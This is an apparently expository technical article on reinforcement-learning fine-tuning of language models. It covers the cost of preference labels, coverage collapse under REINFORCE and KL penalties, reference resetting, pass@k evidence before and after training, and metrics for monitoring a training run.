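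Changing the prompt takes even fewer resources. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) gave pretrained models different behavioural instructions for different samples. Pass@256 rose from 0.512 to 0.544 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.633 to 0.558 for a 4-billion-parameter model. More than a fifth of the larger model's ordinary samples exceeded the response length limit, which may have restricted its coverage more than a lack of variety did. It is worth measuring pass@k with and without such instructions before relying on them.

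None of these experiments trained a policy on comparison labels. The closest evidence with preference data concerns the selection of prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the tenth of prompts on which preferences between responses were predicted to vary most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO on the human labels for those prompts had a length-controlled score of 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 32.5% and 28.8% after DPO on all the labels. The differences are small, but getting equal performance from a tenth of the labels is useful. This supports using computation before labelling, though it doesn't test whether selection finds rare responses.

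### When samples are cheaper than labels

Let a label cost a, a sampled response cost s, and a novelty check on a pair cost f. If a share m of pairs are informative, labelling every pair costs (a + 2s)/m for each informative one. Filtering first costs a + (2s + f)/m. Filtering is cheaper whenever

f < a·(1 − m),

so it pays if a novelty check costs less than the labels it saves. This assumes that the filter recognises every informative pair.

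The saving depends on who labels the pairs. In the two-response case at β = 0.02, only 0.39% of pairs contain both responses, and a reliable update requires 76 such pairs. The table shows the total cost, assuming each response costs $0.001 and the novelty check costs almost nothing.

| Labeller | Label every pair | Label only mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at $0.50 per label | $9,900 | $77 |
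| AI model, at $0.001 per label | $59 | $40 |

Filtering cuts the cost by more than 99% with human labels but by only about a third with AI labels, and the smaller saving may not justify the extra engineering. Tuyls and colleagues likewise recommend their method, which saves checks but not computation, where feedback is expensive, such as from expert annotators.

Sampling becomes the main expense for very rare responses. At $0.001 per draw, finding one response with probability p costs $0.001/p on average. If an expert would write a good response for $50, sampling costs more once p falls below one in 50,000.

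A flat pass@k curve doesn't settle whether more draws are worthwhile, since the unsolved prompts may be hopeless or merely unlucky. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a way to find out whether sampling or judging is the bottleneck, by computing

(system accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1),

where the system picks one of k responses without seeing the correct answer. Suppose pass@1 is 40% and pass@64 is 80%. If the system reaches only 50%, it captures a quarter of the available gain, and better labels for its reward model would help more than further samples. If it reaches 76%, it already captures 90%, and most of the remaining failures are prompts where the pool contains no correct response. Those prompts need more draws or responses from another source.

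## Keeping good responses likely during optimisation

A pool of samples may contain no good response because the model never produced one, or because training made it stop producing them. In the November 2026 paper that defines response coverage, Huang and colleagues proved that training can cause this loss even when coverage was excellent at the start.

They studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise average reward. In their example, the reference policy produces the best response one time in six, so response coverage is 6. REINFORCE can still make that response exponentially unlikely while average reward rises at every step, which they call coverage collapse. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so it doesn't depend on sampling noise or interference between responses.

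### How the best response loses out

The paper's simulation uses a version with larger reward gaps. There is one prompt. The best response has reward 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, a middling response has reward 0.8 and a probability of 1/3, and 100 worthless responses share the rest. Each response has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. REINFORCE changes the score of response y in proportion to

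π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

The average reward starts at 0.33, so the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.0625 × 0.67 = 0.042 and the middling response's at 0.333 × 0.47 = 0.157. The middling response gains almost four times as fast because the policy produces it more often. Both scores rise, but the probabilities must sum to one, so the best response's probability falls. With no KL penalty and a learning rate of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

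| Step | Best response | Middling response | Worthless responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 33% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 72% | 25% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 98% | 1.5% | 0.79 |

By step 100, avoiding worthless responses can add almost nothing more to the policy's reward. Switching to the best response would add 0.2, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by the response's probability, which is 0.003, so reward barely rises for many steps. With a weak KL penalty, the paper's run took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

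In the theorem, the middling response has reward 1 − 3ε. Before REINFORCE comes within ε of the best reward and stays there, the inverse probability of the best response grows to at least exp(1/(4√ε))/7. At ε = 0.0001 that is about 10 billion, and recovery takes at least 57 billion steps at a learning rate of 0.2. But a policy stuck on the middling response loses only 0.0003 in reward at that ε, and at ε = 0.01 the bound is too weak to show any collapse. The theorem proves that good initial coverage isn't enough, but the simulation, where the policy loses 0.2 for thousands of steps, is a better guide to how much this could matter.

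### Why a fixed reference doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, which still produces the best response fairly often. But the penalty must be weak enough for the optimal policy to earn a high average reward, and a penalty that weak pulls strongly only after the best response has lost most of its probability. In the simulation, the largest β that keeps the target policy's average reward at 0.991 is about 0.042. When the best response has become 20 times rarer than at the start, this penalty adds only 0.042 × log 20 = 0.13 to its effective reward, and the gradient again multiplies that by the response's tiny probability.

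A penalty of β = 1.28 would prevent the collapse, but its target policy still produces worthless responses 44% of the time and has an average reward of 0.47. This trade-off also appears in the paper's upper bound for exact gradient ascent with a fixed reference. For policies that are linear in fixed features, the number of steps needed to approach the penalised optimum contains a factor of exp(D/β), where D reflects the scale of the rewards and features. This factor is about 2.7 when β equals D, but about 5 × 10²¹ when β is a fiftieth of D.

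The theorem defines success by reward alone, so it does not cover the case where someone wants the target policy for a fairly large β and accepts that policy's lower reward.

### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to take many small steps, each with a strong penalty. Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD) starts with the current policy π₀ equal to the original reference, and in each round t it does the following:

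1. Make the current policy π_t the new reference. With KL weight β′, this round's target is proportional to π_t·exp(r/β′).
2. Train towards that target with some inner method, which may take many gradient steps. The result is π_{t+1}.

If every round reaches its target exactly, the best response always has the largest multiplier, so its probability never falls. In the simulation, the first round at β′ = 1.28 raises it from 6.3% to 10%. After t exact rounds, the average reward is within β′·log(C_resp)/t of the best possible. The paper's run took 100 gradient steps per round and reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in the thirtieth round. With 10 steps per round, it reached 0.99 after 520 steps.

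Real training only approximates each target. The main theorem allows this if the KL divergence from π_{t+1} to its target is at most

1 / (64 · C_resp · T² · log(eT)),

where T is the number of rounds. The final shortfall is then at most β′·log(2·C_resp)/T, and for most prompts every policy along the way produces a best response at least half as often as the original reference did. With C_resp = 6, β′ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this takes 249 rounds, "most prompts" means at least 80%, and the permitted error per round is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. No language-model run is likely to meet that tolerance. Huang and colleagues note that common practice takes one to four gradient steps on each batch, whereas their theory favours solving each round more thoroughly.

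#### Versions of familiar methods

The condition above applies to any policy, but a practitioner also needs to know whether an inner loop can meet it. Most of the paper's results on this question are for softmax linear policies, where fixed features determine both the log-probabilities and the reward. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, B is the largest feature length times the length of the reward's parameter vector, and d is the number of features.

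| Method | Inner loop | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | Raises reward minus the penalty, reusing one batch | C_resp·B³/ε³ | d times as many |
| KimiPO | Fits β′·log(π/π_t) to reward minus average reward | C_resp^(5/4)·(B/ε)^(7/2) | d times as many |
| On-policy REBEL | Fits differences in log-ratio to differences in reward | C_resp·B³/ε³ | Same order as the steps |

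KimiPO follows the method used to train Moonshot's Kimi models. It subtracts the average reward, which introduces a bias towards staying near π_t, so it needs a stronger penalty and more rounds. REBEL removes this bias by comparing two responses to the same prompt.

PPO and GRPO usually also clip the ratio π/π_t, so that a response stops adding to the objective once its probability has changed enough. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, scores each response against the average for a group of responses sampled for the same prompt.) Huang and colleagues found that clipping limits the number of samples needed when ratios become large, but doesn't replace the penalty. Their guarantee for the clipped version covers more general policies but assumes access to a solver for each round's optimisation problem.

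At C_resp = 6, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula C_resp·B³/ε³ gives 6 million steps, far more than any of the simulated runs took. The bounds show that the number of steps doesn't grow exponentially, but they aren't useful for planning a run.

The paper describes online DPO with a fixed reference as prone to the same collapse, because its squared-loss version has the same optimum as the penalised objective. The shared optimum is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that online DPO collapses, because optimisation can take different paths to the same optimum under different losses. The theorem covers only gradient ascent on the penalised objective.

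### What resetting changes for preference learning

Resetting the reference removes the pull towards the original π_ref. If training continues, the policy keeps moving towards the highest-reward responses, and no term in the loss measures how far it has moved from the original π_ref. As with REBEL's moving reference, n rounds divide the effective KL weight by n if each is solved exactly, so the 249-round example would end at the target policy for β = 1/249, about 0.004.

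Training with resets can still reach the target policy for a given β if it stops after the right number of rounds. In the simulation, 30 rounds at β = 1.28 correspond to a single β of 0.043, which gives almost the same target that REINFORCE approached slowly. Errors from each round carry over to the next, so it's still worth measuring the final policy's divergence from the original reference.

The guarantees assume that the learner observes the true numerical reward of every response it samples. In preference learning, the learner has only an estimate fitted to comparisons, and resets compound any error in that estimate. Suppose a frozen reward model overestimates one response's reward by 0.1. After 249 rounds at β′ = 1, the error alone has multiplied that response's odds by exp(24.9), about 65 billion. Under APMD, the responses that the reward model scores highest stay likely, but they may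 be bad. Fresh labels between rounds can correct the estimate, but this requires more comparisons. According to Huang and colleagues, the DeepSeekMath training procedure resets its reference when it retrains the reward model, which is a sensible time to reset.

### Pass@k before and after training

Most evidence on trained models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The middling-response mechanism can't operate within a single prompt in this setting, since the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. Correct answers can still disappear because prompts share parameters, or because a batch contains no correct answers. If a prompt's success rate is 2%, a group of eight samples has no correct answer 85% of the time. The prompt then gives GRPO no learning signal, while updates for other prompts continue to change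 the model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) on held-out problems fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, 66.6% and 63.9% after 150, 300 and 450 steps, while pass@1 kept rising.

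The base and trained models solve many of the same problems. On AIME 2024, a competition test with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model might have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had a valid solution in five of six clear cases, and the trained model had one in four of six.

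In their comparison of KL settings, which is relevant to fixed references, adding a penalty with weight 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This agrees with the claim that a weak penalty doesn't protect coverage, though Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why adding one would lower pass@128.

#### Longer training with resets

The main reply is that such runs were too short. ProRL, a line of work at NVIDIA, uses much longer training and periodically resets the reference. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites ProRL's claim that prolonged training can itself extend the range of problems a model solves. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. They trained it on five kinds of task for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight successive runs. When validation scores dropped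 or stopped improving, they often made the latest policy the new reference and reset the optimiser's state. Extending the first run without a reset caused a sharp drop in performance on programming problems.

Average scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. On harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The report gives no pass@k comparison, so these gains could come from making solutions the model already produced more likely. The data, response length and number of samples also changed between runs, so the effect of the resets is hard to isolate. The KL weight was 0.0001, whereas Huang and colleagues' guarantees require one on the scale of the rewards.

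#### Evidence from 2026

Later results support both sides. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Source | Model and task | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, training problems | 9.9 → 42.5 | 67.2 → 64.3 (k = 256) |
| Yue and colleagues | Same model, held-out problems | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 (k = 256) |
| Yue and colleagues | Same model, MATH500 | 34.5 → 76.3 | 96.2 → 95.4 (k = 256) |
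| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7 → 63.3 (k = 64) |
| *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* | LLM agent, one task category | 36.3 → 33.5 | 77 → about 81 (k = 64) |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities and does not expand them. The two pass@64 figures equal 20/30 and 19/30, so on a test the size of AIME they would differ by one problem.

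*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion for agents that act over several steps. In one category of tasks, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base agent with one attempt and 4 points better with 64. In another, the models stayed within 5 points of each other in no consistent order. The paper attributes the gain to problems the base agent couldn't solve with any number of attempts, but a test with 64 attempts can't show that.

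*Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its pretrained state, found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. A study that compares only the endpoints, or starts from a model already trained beyond pretraining, could miss the early rise in pass@1024.

Token limits can also distort these comparisons, because base models tend to write longer answers and so have more of them cut off. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with its trained version on 1,000 prompts. The shortest limit, 8,000 tokens, cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers. The paper shows that tight limits can create a false crossover or hide a real one. But some losses were real. On two AIME 2024 problems, the base model succeeded 53 and 52 times in two independent sets of 64 attempts, while the trained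 model had no successes in either set.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in ten, a test at k = 256 shows a new ability, but in terms of density ratios the policy has only become more concentrated. The target policy in KL-regularised learning is always a reweighted reference policy, so any run that reaches this target has only reweighted the reference. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that expansion needs outside responses or search, because ordinary training mostly reweights what the model samples. The drop in large-k success is well supported for several mathematics and coding models, but *Ring-Zero* and the agent results weaken the claim that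 training can't extend what a model solves in practice.

### What to monitor in a run

Pass@k at large k, on a fixed set of prompts, is the most direct check on coverage. It needs the same sampling settings and a generous token limit at every checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt makes small changes easier to detect. If the model stops solving 25 of 500 prompts and starts solving 10 others, the net loss of 15 is about 2.5 standard errors (15/√35). Such a loss shows that some solutions have become rarer, but not that they are gone, because zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a success rate of 4.6%. Pass@k can also stay stable while the best answers disappear, if the verifier accepts mediocre ones.

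Entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, needs no labels and gives an early warning. A sharp fall shows that the policy is concentrating, but not which responses it is concentrating on. In the simulation, entropy falls when the policy settles on the middling response and would fall just as far if it settled on the best one. Restoring entropy does not restore coverage either. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In *Scaling Up RL*, one clipping setting kept entropy higher and gave worse results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues against a single entropy target for all prompts, because easy prompts benefit from concentration and borderline ones need variety.

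The log-probability of known good responses can reveal a decline that sampling would miss. If a response's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, 64 samples will probably not include it either before or after the fall, but its log-probability drops by 6.9. It's best to store several good responses and some mediocre ones for each prompt, and to track the gap in log-probability between the two groups. In the simulation, the odds of the best response against the middling one fall from 0.19 to 0.05 in the first ten steps, while average reward nearly doubles. A single good response can become less likely because probability has moved to another wording of the same answer, so a fall across many good responses is much stronger evidence of a problem than a fall in one.

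A plateau in reward can mean that the policy has reached its target, that the penalty is limiting its improvement, or that it has settled on middling responses. Best-of-N sampling from the original reference helps to distinguish these cases. In the simulation, 47 draws from the starting policy include the best response with 95% probability, and comparing it with the plateaued policy's output shows that a better response exists. With a learned reward model, annotators should make that comparison, because the model may overrate the top-scoring draw. If the reference's best draws are clearly better, the practitioner can go back to an earlier checkpoint or add those draws to the training data. If they are no better, the policy may still be missing responses that the reference produces less than about once in N draws.
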